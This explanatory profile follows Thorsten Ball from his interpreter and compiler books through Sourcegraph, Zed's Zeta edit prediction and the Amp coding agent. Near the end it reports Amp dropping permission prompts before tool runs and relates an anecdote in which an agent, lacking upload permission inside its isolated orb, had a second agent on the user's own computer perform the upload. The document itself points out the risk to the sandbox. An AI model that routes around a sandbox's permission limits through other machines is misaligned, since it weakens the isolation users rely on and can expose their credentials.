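# Thorsten Ball: from interpreter books to Sourcegraph, Zed and Amp

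## Who is Thorsten Ball, and why did he write books about interpreters and compilers?

Thorsten Ball is a German software engineer and writer. He wrote and self-published two books that teach readers to build a programming language, *Writing An Interpreter In Go* (2016) and *Writing A Compiler In Go* (2018). He later helped create Amp, a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. A language model is an AI system that continues a text, including code and instructions to other programs.

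Between writing the books and working on Amp, Ball worked for two companies that make tools for programmers. In 2019 he joined Sourcegraph, whose main product was a search engine for source code. Around the start of 2024 he moved to Zed, which makes a code editor of the same name. He left Zed in January 2025 and went back to Sourcegraph, where work on Amp began in February. Amp became a separate company in December 2025. In *About me*, Ball describes himself as a co-creator and co-founder of Amp. The company has twenty co-founders.

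The books cover two ways to run source code. An interpreter reads the code and carries it out directly, while a compiler translates it into another form, such as instructions for a machine. In a 2019 episode of the CoRecursive podcast, *Learning About Compilers and Bytecode With Thorsten Ball*, Ball compared the two to ways of translating an English speech for a friend who understands only German. An interpreter translates each sentence as it is spoken, while a compiler waits until the speech ends and gives the friend a written translation of the whole thing. He added that in practice many modern language systems do some of both.

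### Philosophy student to web developer

Ball had no formal training in any of this. As a teenager he built websites, chat bots and small Python scripts, then stopped programming and played guitar for a few years. In *Professional Programming*, Ball (2022) recalls that a request for another website brought him back to programming in his twenties and made him wonder whether to keep studying philosophy at university. He decided when he was offered a paid internship, and in April 2012 he started earning a salary as a programmer. He then took a junior post with the same employer, and later worked at a small German startup and at a startup inside a large German corporation.

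Ball wrote web applications, at first in Ruby and JavaScript. For a long time he blamed himself whenever he missed a bug while reviewing a colleague's code, until he found out that everyone else missed bugs too. He spent much of his free time on technical books and side projects. The reason he gives is that some companies would overlook a missing degree if a candidate was demonstrably good. On CoRecursive he called himself a "college dropout" and described compilers as a huge blind spot, a subject other programmers spoke of with respect and he had never taken a course in.

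### The missing parser

Ball's first book grew out of an omission in *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a textbook by Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman that he worked through in 2015. The textbook uses Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and its fourth chapter presents a Lisp interpreter written in only about 400 lines of Lisp. In *Why I Wrote a Book About Interpreters*, Ball (2016) says he had a friend design a poster of those lines, which hung by his office desk for more than a year.

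Then he noticed that the program was so short because it had no parser, the component that works out the structure of the source text. A parser is easy to leave out in Lisp because programmers write 1 + 2 as (+ 1 2), and the brackets already mark the structure that a parser would have to work out in most other languages. Ball wanted to know how parsers worked.

That same summer he read "Rich Programmer Food", an essay by Steve Yegge, a programmer who later became his manager. Yegge argues that learning about compilers is useful in practice, because editors and other tools also have to analyze source code. A programmer who has written a compiler can fix broken syntax highlighting or indentation without waiting for the toolmaker. Ball told a friend that he was going to write a compiler, and the friend, rather unimpressed, told him to do it. He started with an interpreter because it is easier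 for a beginner to build.

Ball was frustrated that the available reading was either the "dragon book", the nickname of a standard and very theoretical compiler textbook, or a blog post about a 50-line Lisp. So he decided to write the book he had been looking for, *Writing An Interpreter In Go*, which took eleven months. He spent four months building the language, called Monkey, and seven writing, according to *What I didn't do to write a book* (Ball, 2017). He got up at 5:45 every day and wrote at home and on the train, though he spent some mornings drinking coffee and browsing, and some days he wrote only one sentence. When he announced the book on the website Product Hunt, he mentioned that he had paused halfway through to get married.

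This is all Ball's own account, and he published the main version a week after the book went on sale, when blog posts were his main advertising. Still, he told much the same story two months later in Tomassetti's *Interview with Thorsten Ball* and again on the podcast in 2019. In the interview he also said that he wanted to understand how existing languages worked and had never aimed to create his own.

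### How the first book gets from 1 + 2 to 3

Monkey is a small language that looks somewhat like C. It has integers, booleans, strings, arrays and hashes (tables that look up values by key), and a program can pass functions around like any other value. In *Writing An Interpreter In Go*, Ball (2016) promises that the reader will start with no code and end with a working Monkey interpreter. The expression 1 + 2 is enough to show the interpreter's main parts.

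The expression 1 + 2 starts as five characters, two of them spaces. The lexer drops the spaces and turns the rest into three tokens, the smallest meaningful units of the language: the integer 1, a plus sign and the integer 2.

The parser then arranges the tokens in a syntax tree, a data structure that records which parts belong together. The tree for 1 + 2 has a node for the addition at the top, with the integer 1 on its left branch and the integer 2 on its right. The tree becomes useful with 1 + 2 * 3, where the parser has to place the multiplication beneath the addition so that 2 and 3 are multiplied first. Ball uses a method named after its inventor, Vaughan Pratt. Every operator has a rank, and a number between two operators goes to the one with the higher rank, so the 2 goes to the multiplication.

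The evaluator comes last and walks the tree. In *Putting Eval In Go*, Ball (2016) shows the idea in about 70 lines of Go, the language readers of both books write their code in. Go's ready-made parser handles the earlier steps. A function called Eval checks what kind of node it has. If the node is an integer, Eval returns its value. If it is an addition, such as 1 + 2, Eval calls itself on the left branch to get 1 and on the right branch to get 2, then adds them. Each branch may itself be a calculation, so the same few lines can handle a tree of any depth. Variables also require a dictionary. After `let x = 7`, the evaluator stores 7 under the name x, and it looks up that name when it reaches `x + 2`.

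### What the second book changes

The sequel keeps the lexer, the parser and the tree, but replaces the tree-walking evaluator. Ball told Tomassetti at the start of 2017 that he had already added a compiler to Monkey without changing the earlier stages. In *The Lost Chapter*, Ball (2017) also mentioned a Monkey project he was not ready to talk about, presumably the second book.

The new compiler goes through the tree once and writes instructions to run later. For 1 + 2, it first puts the two numbers in a list of constants, with 1 at position 0 and 2 at position 1. It then emits three instructions. Each starts with a single byte that identifies the operation, which is why programmers call this bytecode. An instruction to load a constant has two more bytes for the constant's position in the list.

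| Instruction | Bytes | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load constant 0 | 00 00 00 | 1 |
| Load constant 1 | 00 00 01 | 1, 2 |
| Add | 01 | 3 |

A bytecode virtual machine runs these seven bytes. It is a program that runs compact instructions from a compiler, as a processor runs machine code. It repeatedly fetches the next instruction, decodes it and executes it. Monkey's virtual machine is a stack machine, which does arithmetic on a pile of values and adds or removes them only at the top. The add instruction takes the top two values off the pile and puts their sum back.

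Ball compiled Monkey for a virtual machine written in Go, which runs wherever Go does. Compiling to the machine code of a real processor would have made programs run even faster, but each type of processor would have needed its own compiler. Ball's reasoning appears in *Compiler written in Go for the Monkey language*, a reader's project page that reproduces passages from the book.

### Why bytecode usually runs faster

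A tree-walking evaluator has to identify each node every time it reaches it. If x + 2 is in a loop that runs 500 times, the evaluator identifies the addition, the name and the number 500 times. The compiler identifies them once and records the result.

Ball (2017) had made the same point in *A Virtual Brainfuck Machine In Go*, using a joke language with eight one-character instructions. His first interpreter took about 70 seconds to run a program that draws a fractal. It fetched and decoded five plus signs in a row one at a time, and whenever it had to jump at a loop bracket, it searched the program again for the matching one. So he wrote a small compiler that combines the five plus signs into one instruction to add 5 and records the position of each bracket's match.

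The test for Monkey computes the 35th Fibonacci number with a function that calls itself nearly 30 million times. The project page lists 27.2 seconds for the evaluator, 8.9 seconds for the virtual machine, and a speedup of 3.3 times. Those times give a ratio of about 3.1, so the 3.3 probably comes from truncating them to 27 and 8 seconds. Ball (2018), in *Writing A Compiler In Go*, advertises a 3x speedup and notes that the book does not explicitly aim for speed.

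This is only one benchmark, and a favourable one, because the program returns to the same few nodes millions of times. For a line that runs once, compiling adds work and saves little time. Danny van Kooten rebuilt Monkey in C, which tends to produce faster programs than Go, and his figures give some idea of how the design compares with real languages. He reports in *Writing a bytecode interpreter* that his bytecode version computed the same Fibonacci number in 0.82 seconds. On his machine, Python 3.7 took 2.3 seconds, and Node 15, which compiles JavaScript to machine code while the program runs, took 0.2.

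### All the code, little of the theory

Ball's books include every line of code and use only Go's standard library. Many tutorials use a parser generator, a tool that writes the parser automatically. Ball told Tomassetti that this had annoyed him as a learner, and that readers who have built a parser by hand will at least know what problem the tool solves. He picked Go because it is small and easy to read, even for people who have never used it. Ruby would have needed fewer lines, but programmers using it are tempted to write code that readers can't translate into their own favourite language.

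Ball usually writes tests before the code that satisfies them. *A Macro System For Monkey*, a free extra chapter from 2017, is a good example. It adds macros, which are code that writes other code, and for these Monkey needs a function called quote that returns its argument without evaluating it. Ball first writes a test for quote, which fails because Monkey has no function of that name. He can't make quote a built-in function, because Monkey evaluates arguments before it calls any function. He instead adds a special case to Eval, which he concedes is not the most beautiful solution, and the test passes. He taught in a similar way in a 2025 tutorial on building a coding agent.

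This approach leaves out a lot. Ball says in *Books* that the first book is not about theory, so readers who want the mathematics of formal grammars will need another source. Monkey also has no for or while loops, because functions and conditionals can do the same job. Ball said on CoRecursive that the finished system has about 6,000 lines of code including tests, compared with about 15 million for GCC, a widely used compiler. Much of the difference is code that production compilers need for precise error messages, support for many kinds of processor, and optimisation (rewriting a program so that it runs faster). In a review on Ball's page for the first book, one buyer asks for another volume on optimisation or native machine code, but Ball has not published a third Monkey book.

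### Self-publishing and readers

Ball self-published both books. In *The Tools I Use To Write Books* (2018), he describes writing them as text files and using three existing programs to produce the PDF, web and e-reader editions. He had been tempted to write his own tool for embedding code in the text, and was pleased to finish with "two books and zero tools". According to Tomassetti's interview, he bought no advertising for the first book. He set up a mailing list, wrote blog posts on related subjects and shared them on Reddit, Hacker News and Twitter.

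The first book costs $29 as an e-book and $39 as a paperback, which Amazon prints and ships. Anyone who finds that too expensive can send Ball a photograph of where they live and name a price. The book has appeared in Japanese and Chinese, and Ball says it is rated 4.6 on Amazon and Goodreads.

Ball has written that in certain circles the books are "something close to classics". The praise on his own pages is selected, but some of it comes from people who know the field well. Bob Nystrom, who wrote the competing *Crafting Interpreters*, said that Ball's book gets readers to a working interpreter with "less prose to wade through". Chris Seaton, who founded a fast implementation of Ruby, rated both books well above average for depth and clarity. Readers with no part in the marketing also think well of the books. Ercolano (2019) reports in *Writing a Bytecode Compiler and Virtual Machine in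 Go* finishing the second book during a stay at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York, and presenting the result there.

Readers' own versions of Monkey are probably better evidence than the reviews. Ball counts nearly 100 of them in more than 25 programming languages, including Rust, Zig and Haskell. Someone who writes Monkey in Haskell can't just copy the Go code, and has to understand it well enough to express it in a very different language.

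## What did Ball build at Sourcegraph and Zed, and why did he leave each?

When Ball joined Sourcegraph in April 2019, the company sold search and navigation for source code. A large company keeps its code in many repositories, each holding the files and history of one project. Before changing a function, a programmer has to find all the code that calls it, some of which may be in other teams' repositories. Sourcegraph's customers could search all their repositories at once and jump from a name to its definition. In 2021 those customers included Amazon, Uber and PayPal, according to VentureBeat's *Sourcegraph now lets enterprises automate large scale code changes across repositories*. In his December 2023 farewell post, *Leaving Sourcegraph*, Ball recalls learning that some companies have hundreds of thousands of repositories.

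Jumping to a definition requires software that parses code, which Ball had taught himself to write. He says Steve Yegge's essay led him from compilers to tools that analyze code, and then to Sourcegraph. Ball told The Tuple Podcast in 2024 that when he applied, he offered the company the PDFs of his books as his code sample. The head of engineering took it with good humour but still wanted to watch him program, so Ball chose a live session over a three-hour take-home exercise.

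In his first week, he asked Quinn Slack, the chief executive, what work was most important. Slack told him to think of the company as a playground and look for places where his skills would help.

### Batch Changes

Ball's biggest project in these years was Batch Changes, a tool that makes the same change in many repositories. Suppose a company renames an internal server, and 300 repositories mention the old name in a configuration file. Without such a tool, someone has to find all 300, ask each owner to edit the file, and track the replies, often in a spreadsheet.

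With Batch Changes, a programmer writes one specification file with a search query that finds the 300 repositories and a command that replaces the old name with the new one. The tool runs the command on each repository's code and shows a preview of the results. If they look right to the programmer, the tool opens 300 pull requests, which are proposals to merge the changes into each repository. A dashboard shows which ones the owners have merged.

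The programmer still has to supply the command. It can be any program that edits code, including sed, an old and simple text-replacement tool, according to Sourcegraph's *Introducing Batch Changes* (2021). So the product suits changes that a script can make. It can't force a slow owner to accept them.

Sourcegraph's main evidence of a benefit came from Workiva, a customer whose platform team had to update dozens of repositories whenever a new version of a library came out. Automating these updates cut the time they took by 80%. VentureBeat then cited Sourcegraph for a saving of "up to 80%" for companies in general. That figure appears to come from Workiva alone, and nobody seems to have measured it independently.

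While building Batch Changes, Ball kept telling colleagues that all he wanted was for a customer to wire the company one dollar for it. A year later, he was tagged in a Slack message that read "here's your $1" because the first customer had signed. Ball says the product went on to bring in a significant share of revenue, though he gives no figure. He also credits a colleague named Erik and says the two of them shared a brain for a while.

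### Internal tools and a broken database

Ball also rewrote Sourcegraph's internal developer tooling as sg, a command-line program that the company's engineers used to run and develop Sourcegraph on their own machines. For example, `sg start` starts the default set of services. Sourcegraph's sg documentation recommends writing things in Go even when four lines of shell script would do. On Friday afternoons Ball worked on sg in an open video call where anyone could watch, suggest features or make fun of him. In the first few months, 20 people contributed code.

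Some of the work was emergency repair. Sourcegraph once shipped a release with a new version of glibc, a basic Linux library, in the container that ran its PostgreSQL database. The next day customers reported 404 (page not found) errors. Ball woke up to find American colleagues still on the incident call. He asked, half joking, whether any customer would give them full access to a database. Two hours later one agreed, and the engineers spent an hour dictating queries to him until they found that some indexes no longer returned any rows.

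A database index is sorted, like the index of a book, and the database relies on that order to find an entry. PostgreSQL commonly takes its rules for sorting text from glibc. If a new version of glibc changes those rules, PostgreSQL looks in the wrong part of an older index and finds nothing, although the data is still there. This is probably what happened, but Ball gives only the gist and says he should write a long post about it.

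One of the biggest lessons he took from Sourcegraph was that engineering has to serve the business, "not engineering itself". He told The Tuple Podcast that engineers fall into the trap of thinking the technology matters most. The one-dollar test fits this lesson well because it doesn't measure code quality. He also argued that presenting work to colleagues improves it, because he often found bugs while recording a demo.

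### Cody

In 2023 Ball worked on Cody, Sourcegraph's AI coding assistant. He also started a newsletter that April, and he remembers being "in the eye of the storm" that year.

A language model isn't trained on a company's private code, so Cody had to supply that code with each question. It couldn't send all of it, because a model has a limited context window, which is the text it can take into account when writing a reply. In a white paper from June of that year, Sourcegraph (2023) put the largest window at 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while customers had millions of lines of code. Cody therefore had to pick out the few files relevant to each question.

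Before anyone asked a question, Sourcegraph's server sent the code to an OpenAI service that turned each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with related meanings get similar numbers, so a search can find a relevant file even if it shares few words with the question.

If a programmer then asked how the company's web pages display timestamps, Cody collected any selected text and, if it seemed useful, the open file. The server checked whether the question needed code from elsewhere. A greeting or a request for more detail on the last answer would not. If the question did need other code, the server searched the embeddings for likely files. Cody put these before the question and sent everything to the model, which at that time was Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT.

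The weak point is the search, because if it picks the wrong files, the model answers without the relevant code. A year later, Sugi (2024) still called context "king" in *The anatomy of an AI coding assistant*, written for Sourcegraph.

Ball doesn't say which parts of Cody he built, and the white paper has no named author. Cody left its testing phase on 14 December 2023, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Sourcegraph launches AI coding assistant Cody into general availability* (2023). Ball left Sourcegraph the same month. The company later replaced Cody with Amp.

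### Out of the shallow end

Ball said he left because he still had many things to learn as an engineer. After four and a half years, he felt he had drifted into the shallow end of the pool and wanted to jump back into the deep end. His farewell post is affectionate towards the company and doesn't hint at a dispute, though a public goodbye to former colleagues might not mention one.

Ball had already looked at one other job while at Sourcegraph, working on a compiler. He sent that company the source code of an optimizing compiler he had been writing in Rust for three years, but its recruiters still wanted six interviews, a pairing session and a take-home exercise. He dropped out partly because of this.

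Getting hired at Zed was much easier. Ball sent Nathan Sobo, its chief executive, a one-line message asking whether the company was hiring. Sobo said no, but suggested they talk anyway. After an informal programming session with another founder, Antonio Scandurra, Ball got an offer without ever sending a résumé.

### A year of pairing at Zed

Zed is a code editor written in Rust, a language suited to fast, low-level programs. Its three founders had built Atom, an editor based on web technology, at GitHub. They found that Atom could not become faster than the browser engine underneath it, so they started again and built the new editor "like a video game" (Zed, 2026), with the graphics processor drawing the window. Zed reached version 1.0 in April 2026, more than a year after Ball left.

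Ball started at Zed in January 2024. People there worked mainly by pairing, in which two or more programmers work on the same code at once, and Zed has shared editing and voice calls built in for this. In *The Lightness of Unscheduled Calls*, Ball guesses that he had about 25 unplanned sessions in his first 20 working days. On the podcast, he described fixing a bug one afternoon with an outside volunteer. They got stuck on a type error in Rust, and several more people dropped in to help. A colleague solved it in 20 minutes, left for another call, and came back later to check on them.

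Ball writes in his newsletter that by the time he left, his colleagues had merged nearly 500 of his pull requests. He also lists what he had learned about, including X11, SSH and "Sum Trees". The number shows that he was busy, but a pull request can be anything from a one-line fix to a large feature, and he doesn't say which features were his.

Zed ran only on macOS when Ball arrived. Its Linux version came out in July 2024, and in October Zed added remote editing over SSH, a standard way to connect securely to another computer. Remote editing keeps the window on the programmer's laptop and runs heavy work, such as code analysis, on a more powerful machine elsewhere. Ball contributed to both projects, which were team efforts. Zed's blog credits the Linux announcement to Mikayla Maki and the SSH one to Conrad Irwin.

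Zed keeps text in a data structure called the SumTree, which the founders designed before Ball joined. He explained it in *Rope & SumTree*, a Zed post from April 2024. If an editor stores a file as one long string, inserting a word in the middle of 20,000 lines may require moving everything after it. Zed instead cuts the text into small chunks and stores them in a tree. Each branch keeps a summary of the text below it, such as its length and number of lines.

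The summaries let the editor find a position without reading the whole file. Ball gives the example of finding position 26, counting from zero, in a text of three lines. The first line has 10 characters, including the line break, and the second has 25, so position 26 is 16 characters into the second line. In a large file, the editor does the same sum with whole branches and skips thousands of lines at a time. The tree also lets Zed take a snapshot of the text with little work, and after every edit Zed passes one to a background parser to update the syntax highlighting.

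Ball says he wrote 14 posts for Zed. The blog's index has 13 under his name. Five are interviews with the founders, and eight explain how the editor works. He began the interviews in his first week because he was curious and thought the business needed more people to know about it.

### Predicting an edit

Ball spent his last two to three months at Zed on edit prediction, an editor feature in which a model proposes the programmer's next change. Many coding models learn a different task, fill-in-the-middle, in which they receive the code before and after the cursor and write what belongs between. This works well for finishing a line, but the model can only add text at one spot.

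Zeta, the model that Zed released, suggests changes to existing code. Suppose a programmer deletes the field `email` from the definition of a customer record, but a function a few lines below still fills in that field. Zeta receives the recent edits, the cursor position and the surrounding code, and returns all of that code rewritten without the line that fills in `email`. The editor shows the deletion as a suggestion, and the programmer presses tab to accept it.

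The model rewrites a whole passage even to remove one line because, as Zed (2025) explains in its launch post, models were not very good at producing small, precise edits but excelled at rewriting larger chunks. This made predictions slower, since the model had to produce far more text. Zed wanted half of all predictions to arrive within 200 milliseconds and 90% within 500, and the first versions were much too slow.

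The engineers got around this with speculative decoding. A language model normally produces one token at a time. But most of Zeta's output repeats its input, so the system can use a stretch of the original code as a guess at what comes next, and the model can check the whole stretch at once. It generates token by token only where the guess fails.

Ball tried the equivalent feature in Cursor, a rival editor, to see what it could do. In *There's Beauty in AI*, he describes deleting a field and then pressing tab repeatedly as the model proposed removing it from the constructor, the setter, the getter and a formatting function. He had used the editor Vim seriously for 15 years and could type 130 words a minute, but he had to admit that Cursor was faster than he could ever be.

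### How Zed trained and tested Zeta

The team wrote tests before any other code. Ordinary tests compare a program's output with one expected answer, but a model's output can vary between runs, and there are usually several good ways to write the same code. So the engineers described what they wanted in plain English and had Claude judge the result. One test gave Zeta an unfinished sorting function that split a list in two around a chosen value. To pass, Zeta had to complete the function so that it sorted both parts.

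Ball was using this method in his final weeks on the job. *Judging Code* shows readers how to build a small judge that scores a web page from 0 to 5 against a list of conditions. Ball ran the same check ten times, got the same score each time, and called that more reliable than most integration tests he had seen.

But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In one of Ball's printed examples, Claude reported that the page met three of four optional conditions, although there were only three optional conditions and the page met two. The score of 4 was correct anyway, because two out of three is a majority. With a stricter scoring rule, the same miscount could have produced a wrong score.

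The team first built the predictor by giving written instructions to a ready-made model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It passed the first four or five tests, but as the list grew, changing the instructions to pass a new test made old ones fail. The model was also too large to be fast. The engineers switched to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it by training it further on examples of the task.

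They had no examples of real edits, so they had Claude generate about 50. These were enough for a rough version of the model that Zed's staff could try, and their use of it brought the collection to about 400. The model improved a lot, but it sometimes deleted or inserted code at random when it was given a small part of a large file, and more examples of good edits didn't seem to help. The team then used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on good and bad answers together. About 150 carefully chosen examples significantly improved the model's behaviour in these cases.

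Zed published Zeta and its training data on 13 February 2025. The launch post doesn't give figures for how often the model passed the tests or how often programmers accepted its suggestions, so its quality at release is hard to judge. According to Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*, published in March 2026, its successor, Zeta2, learned from nearly 100,000 examples, against about 500 for the first model, and had a 30% better acceptance rate. Zed kept the core architecture from Ball's time but needed far more data than the original handmade set.

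### Ball's share, and the second departure

Scandurra and Sobo signed the launch post, and Scandurra explained the model in the accompanying video with another colleague, Richard Feldman. Ball writes that "we" fine-tuned a model. He clearly worked on the feature and probably on its tests, but nothing published shows who chose the rewriting approach or assembled the training data.

Fine-tuning changed Ball's mind about language models. For two years he had thought of them as slot machines, with results so dependent on luck that it made little sense to put effort into a prompt. Now he began to predict what would happen if the team removed fifty examples of one kind and added more of another. He came to see a model as more like a marble run, with tracks shaped by the training data. He was also surprised by how little a beginner needed: perhaps a hundred text files, a few blog posts and a ready-made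 notebook of code.

Ball left Zed in January 2025, a few weeks before the release. He writes that the year had been full in many ways, but "I was still missing something", and that he had realized this was not what he wanted. He doesn't say what was missing. He talked to a few companies, then went back to Sourcegraph because he had come to believe that programming was changing fundamentally and wanted to be there while it happened.

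## Why did Ball return to Sourcegraph, and how does Amp work?

Ball announced in a single newsletter issue that he was leaving Zed and returning to Sourcegraph, and he insisted that he wasn't going back for the comfort of a familiar place. He writes that when he first joined in 2019, he was interested in compilers, Go and language servers (programs that analyze code for an editor). By the time he returned, he expected programmers' tools to look very different within a few years, and he thought Sourcegraph's founders, Quinn Slack and Beyang Liu, had realized this early.

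Work on Amp began in February 2025. Two months later Ball published a tutorial on building a small coding agent, which is still a good way to understand what Amp does.

### An agent in under 400 lines

In *How to Build an Agent*, Ball (2025) argues that a coding agent is just "an LLM, a loop, and enough tokens", with no secret behind it. The reader writes all the code in Go, as in the Monkey books, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates the agent's replies.

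The first 90 lines make an ordinary chat program. It adds the user's message to a list called `conversation`, sends the whole list to Anthropic's server, then adds Claude's reply to the list and prints it. The program sends the whole list every time because the server doesn't keep the conversation between requests. Claude could turn "Thorsten" into horse-themed nicknames one message after Ball had introduced himself because the second request included his introduction.

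Ball compares a tool call to telling a friend, "wink if you want me to raise my arm". He first demonstrates one without any new code. He tells Claude to write `get_weather` and a place name whenever it needs to know the weather, then asks about Munich. Claude writes `get_weather(Munich)`, which is only text, so Ball does the tool's work by hand. He types back that it is hot and humid, 28 degrees, and Claude uses this in its answer.

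The program then takes over Ball's part. It sends a list of the available tools with every request, including what each one does and what inputs it takes. If Claude's reply contains a tool call, the program runs the function with that name, appends the result to the conversation and sends all of it back without waiting for the user. If the function fails, the program sends the error message instead, so the model can try something else. The loop continues until a reply contains no tool call, and then the user can type again.

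### Following one edit

The finished agent has three tools: `list_files`, `read_file` and `edit_file`. Ball has it write FizzBuzz, a common practice program that prints the numbers from 1 to 100 but replaces multiples of 3 and 5 with words. Claude calls `list_files` to check whether `fizzbuzz.js` exists, finds that it doesn't, and creates it with `edit_file`.

Ball then asks for a version that stops at 15. Claude calls `read_file`, and the program returns the text of the file. Claude then calls `edit_file` with the file's path, a passage to find and its replacement. The old passage contains `fizzBuzz(100)` and the new one `fizzBuzz(15)`. The program saves the change and returns "OK". Claude makes a second call to correct a comment at the top of the file, which Ball hadn't mentioned, and then describes the changes in a reply with no tool call. Ball runs the file himself, because this agent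 has no tool for running commands, and the output stops at 15.

The editing function is an ordinary find-and-replace. According to the description Claude receives, the old passage must occur exactly once in the file, but the function doesn't check this and replaces every occurrence. Claude can create a new file by leaving the old passage empty, but if the file already exists, Go's replace function will insert the new text between all its characters. Ball calls this the most basic version possible, so it's reasonable that he left out the checks, but a product would need them.

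The tutorial shows convincingly that the loop is simple. It is weaker evidence of what such a small agent can do, because FizzBuzz is so common that Claude had probably seen hundreds of versions in training. Ball says Amp added editor integration, better instructions and tools, well-timed feedback and support for several agents, all through "practical engineering and elbow grease". In Conffab's *How to Build an Agent in JavaScript*, a presenter rebuilds the program and adds a prompt that asks the user for permission before Claude reads a file.

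Long conversations are also a problem. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The program resends the whole conversation at each step, so it sends 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000. Model providers often charge less for repeated text, but the cost still climbs, and eventually the conversation no longer fits in the context window. Amp's developers have spent much of their time on both problems.

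### From Cody to Amp

Cody searched for files before the model received the question, whereas in Amp the model finds them itself through tool calls. If it opens the wrong file, it can open another, and after an edit it can run the tests and fix what fails. This takes many more requests to the model than a single answer does.

In *How about keeping both Amp and Cody*, a thread on Sourcegraph's forum, a user who had spent six months with Cody called Amp "a real step change" but couldn't afford to use it as much as Cody. In another thread, *Why is amp so expensive*, a user had paid $0.73 for one conversation that added 154 lines and removed 52, and didn't yet know whether the code worked.

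The team had intended this. By October 2025, Amp's manual listed unconstrained token use, "and therefore cost", as the first principle. The second was that the team would pick the models.

Amp opened to everyone on 15 May 2025, as an extension for the editor VS Code and as a command-line program. Ball (2025) says in *Amp is now available* that it had already been his main tool for ten weeks. He kept his conversations short because Claude 3.7 Sonnet became imprecise after about 100,000 tokens and sometimes tried to fix the same test over and over. Amp didn't ask him to approve each edit. Instead, he used Git, which records versions of code, to keep the changes he liked and discard the rest.

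Latent Space's *Amp*, a podcast interview from September 2025, introduces Ball as "Amp Dictator". In it, he and Slack say their team ships 15 times a day with no code reviews, and explain how. Ball, at least, did often open a new conversation and ask the agent to review its own code, telling it that "someone else" had written it. This can catch bugs, though a model may well miss the same mistake twice.

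The team also removed features quickly, as the dates in Amp's *News* (2026) show.

| Feature | Introduced | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| To-do list for the agent | May 2025 | January 2026 |
| Amp Tab, which predicted edits | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| Advertisements in the free version | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| Handoff, for moving work to a new conversation | October 2025 | May 2026 |
| The Dial, for setting how hard the agent works | July 2026 | November 2026 |

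Amp Tab was the same kind of feature that Ball had helped build in his last months at Zed. It lasted seven months.

### A company of its own

On 2 December 2025, Amp's team announced that it was leaving Sourcegraph to become an independent research lab. Ball was one of the twenty co-founders who signed the announcement. He wrote that week that he couldn't have predicted the move in February or even in May, and that the idea had gone from a "Maybe" to an "Inevitable" within a few months.

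Slack became Amp's chief executive, and Dan Adler, previously a vice president, took over Sourcegraph. HackerNoon's *Sourcegraph spins out Amp to chase the AI coding frontier* reports that the same five investment firms would sit on both boards. Slack and Adler explained that Sourcegraph's corporate customers wanted a consistent service, while Amp was for developers who wanted "to be a year ahead of everyone else". Adler (2025), in *A note from Dan*, adds that Sourcegraph had learned from Amp that some companies weren't ready to let agents work freely on their code. Sourcegraph would offer them AI-assisted code search instead, and also supply that search to agents, including Amp.

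Kemper, Liu and colleagues write in *Amp, Inc* that "Amp is profitable". They give no revenue or costs, and the claim comes only from the company.

The company has since changed its name from Amp, Inc. to Amp Frontier Corporation. A copy of the announcement saved in March 2026 still has the old name, but by July the same text, now titled *Amp Frontier Corporation* and credited to Kemper, Liu and colleagues, used the new one throughout. The name on the website therefore seems to have changed between those months, though the legal change may have a different date. The company doesn't appear to have announced the change. Amp's news list now shows the new name beside the December 2025 entry, which makes it look like the original name.

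### The 2026 rebuild

In February 2026 the team declared that "the coding agent is dead", meaning the kind that runs in an editor's sidebar while a programmer supervises it. They scheduled their own editor extensions for retirement in March. On 6 May they began releasing a rebuilt command-line program, codenamed Neo, which reached all users on 27 May.

In Ball's tutorial, the tools, the loop and the screen where the user types are all part of one program on one computer. The new Amp separates them. In *Joy and Curiosity 85*, Ball describes "the tools here, the interface there, and the loop" in a large system elsewhere. A programmer can therefore start an agent on an office computer and send it messages from a phone.

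When the context window is 90% full, the rebuilt Amp automatically summarizes the conversation and continues in a fresh window that starts with the summary. This is called compaction, and it replaced Handoff, which many users liked. A summary leaves something out, but Ball says in Amp's podcast episode *The Local Dev Env is Dead* (2026) that models had become good enough not to lose track afterwards. His evidence is that colleagues who tried it for a week said they could never go back.

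More contentiously, Amp stopped asking for permission before running tools, unless a user had set up rules. The option for this was previously called `--dangerously-allow-all`. Amp (2026) explains that the old system matched the text of commands against rules, but newer models often work by writing short scripts. A rule that blocks `rm -rf`, a command for deleting whole folders, won't stop a Python script from deleting them. This is a good argument against relying on text matching, but it doesn't follow that agents should run without limits. Users can still turn on the old checks or write their own.

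### Orbs, and agents that start agents

A safer option is to give the agent a computer where it can do less damage. On 30 June 2026 the team launched orbs, which are remote, isolated computers for agents. Each new conversation gets its own orb with a copy of the project's code. At launch an orb had 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory and cost $1.66 an hour, according to Amp's *Agents in Orbs*. It sleeps when not in use. To save time, Amp reuses a snapshot of a prepared orb for new ones for up to 24 hours, according to Ball's (2026) guide to the team's own setup.

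Ball had expected orbs to be a remote copy of his usual working environment, and says he didn't do a great job of explaining in the launch post what had changed. He gave a clearer example on a podcast. He noticed that a tooltip in Amp's web interface appeared before he moved the mouse over the button, so he sent a screenshot and a sentence of explanation to an agent in a new orb. This took him as long as writing a ticket for a colleague would have. He then joined a call with a customer. After the call, the agent reported a fix, and Ball was "pretty sure" it worked.

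Since 17 July an agent has also been able to start other agents and exchange messages and files with them. Amp's *From Agent to Agent* gives the example of a user having four agents test a website at four screen sizes and report back with screenshots.

Ball gives a stranger example in his newsletter. An agent in his orb needed to upload a file but didn't have permission. His own computer did, so the agent suggested that he start Amp there. When he did, it started a second agent on that computer, sent it the file and asked it to do the upload. Ball was delighted, but the story also shows that an orb's isolation depends on the permissions of the other machines its agent can reach. Ball approved this by starting Amp himself, but someone who leaves it running on a computer with valuable passwords may have less idea of what they are allowing.

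In Spaces, launched on 6 November, the user talks to one agent, which directs others by starting and coordinating a separate conversation for each part of the work. Releasebot's *Ampcode Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Amp's announcements, describes a security review of Amp's own code. The agent divided the code into 16 areas, reviewed each in its own conversation and had every finding checked in another. The post doesn't give the number of findings that were real.

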